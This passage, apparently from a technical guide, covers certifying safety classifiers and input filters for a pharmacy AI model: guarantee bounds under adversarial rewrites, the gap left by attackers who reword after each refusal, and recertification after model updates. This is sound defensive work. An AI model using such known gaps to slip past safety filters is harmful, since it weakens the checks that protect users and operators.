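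The classifier was trained only on plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79 percent on those to 59 percent on adversarial rewrites. With the method's main setting, β, at 75 percent, the sets contained the right category for 72 to 78 percent of the rewritten prompts, depending on the number of candidate thresholds. The sets achieved this by being vague, with an average of three to six categories each.

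The guarantee is much weaker than these results. With T prompts and m thresholds, the expected share of prompts whose set contains the right category is at least

β − (2√(ln m) + 1) / T^(1/3)

For the 6,404 rewritten prompts and 32 thresholds, the subtracted term is 25 percentage points, so a β of 75 percent guarantees only 50 percent. Reducing the term to 5 points would take about 840,000 prompts.

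Skalse and colleagues allow an attacker to know the classifier and the method, but they assume the attacker fixes every prompt in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who rewords a request after each refusal. The method also doesn't limit how many violations it misses, since most of its errors could fall on harmful prompts. When a set contains both "safe" and a risk category, the operator has to decide whether to block.

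### Certifying again after a model update

A model update can change every answer and the confidence scores too. Khosravi and Huo point out that a test of the old scores therefore doesn't apply to the new ones. Shire and Kim's tests of probes show how large the effect can be. An operator may not know about an update, and Zollo and colleagues allow for models behind an API only if nobody changes the model without the operator's knowledge. The pharmacy should stay on one model version where the provider permits it, and treat the certificate as void after any change.

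Recertifying an input filter can take little work, because whether a stored request is an attack does not depend on the model. Staff can run the same labelled requests through the updated filter and count the misses without new labelling. To recertify the assistant's answers, they can reuse the questions but have to label the new answers. If they rewrite the prompt after a failed test, they need fresh cases or a method such as Guess-and-Check.

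Each new certificate also has its own chance of being false. With twelve updates a year and δ at 5 percent each time, the chance that at least one certificate is false could be as high as 60 percent. Giving each update a twelfth of 5 percent keeps that chance to at most 5 percent a year, but the bound that 300 clean tests give rises from 1.0 to 1.8 percent. An operator who doesn't know how many updates will come can give each certificate a smaller share of δ than the one before, as Khosravi and Huo do when they restart their bets. The first certificate gets 61 percent of δ, the second 15 percent, the third 7 percent and so on, and the shares never add up to more than δ.

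Labelling takes time, so the pharmacy should run the new model on stored questions while the old one still serves customers, and switch only once the new one has passed. If the provider withdraws the old version first, the pharmacy can send dosing questions to a pharmacist until the labelling is finished.
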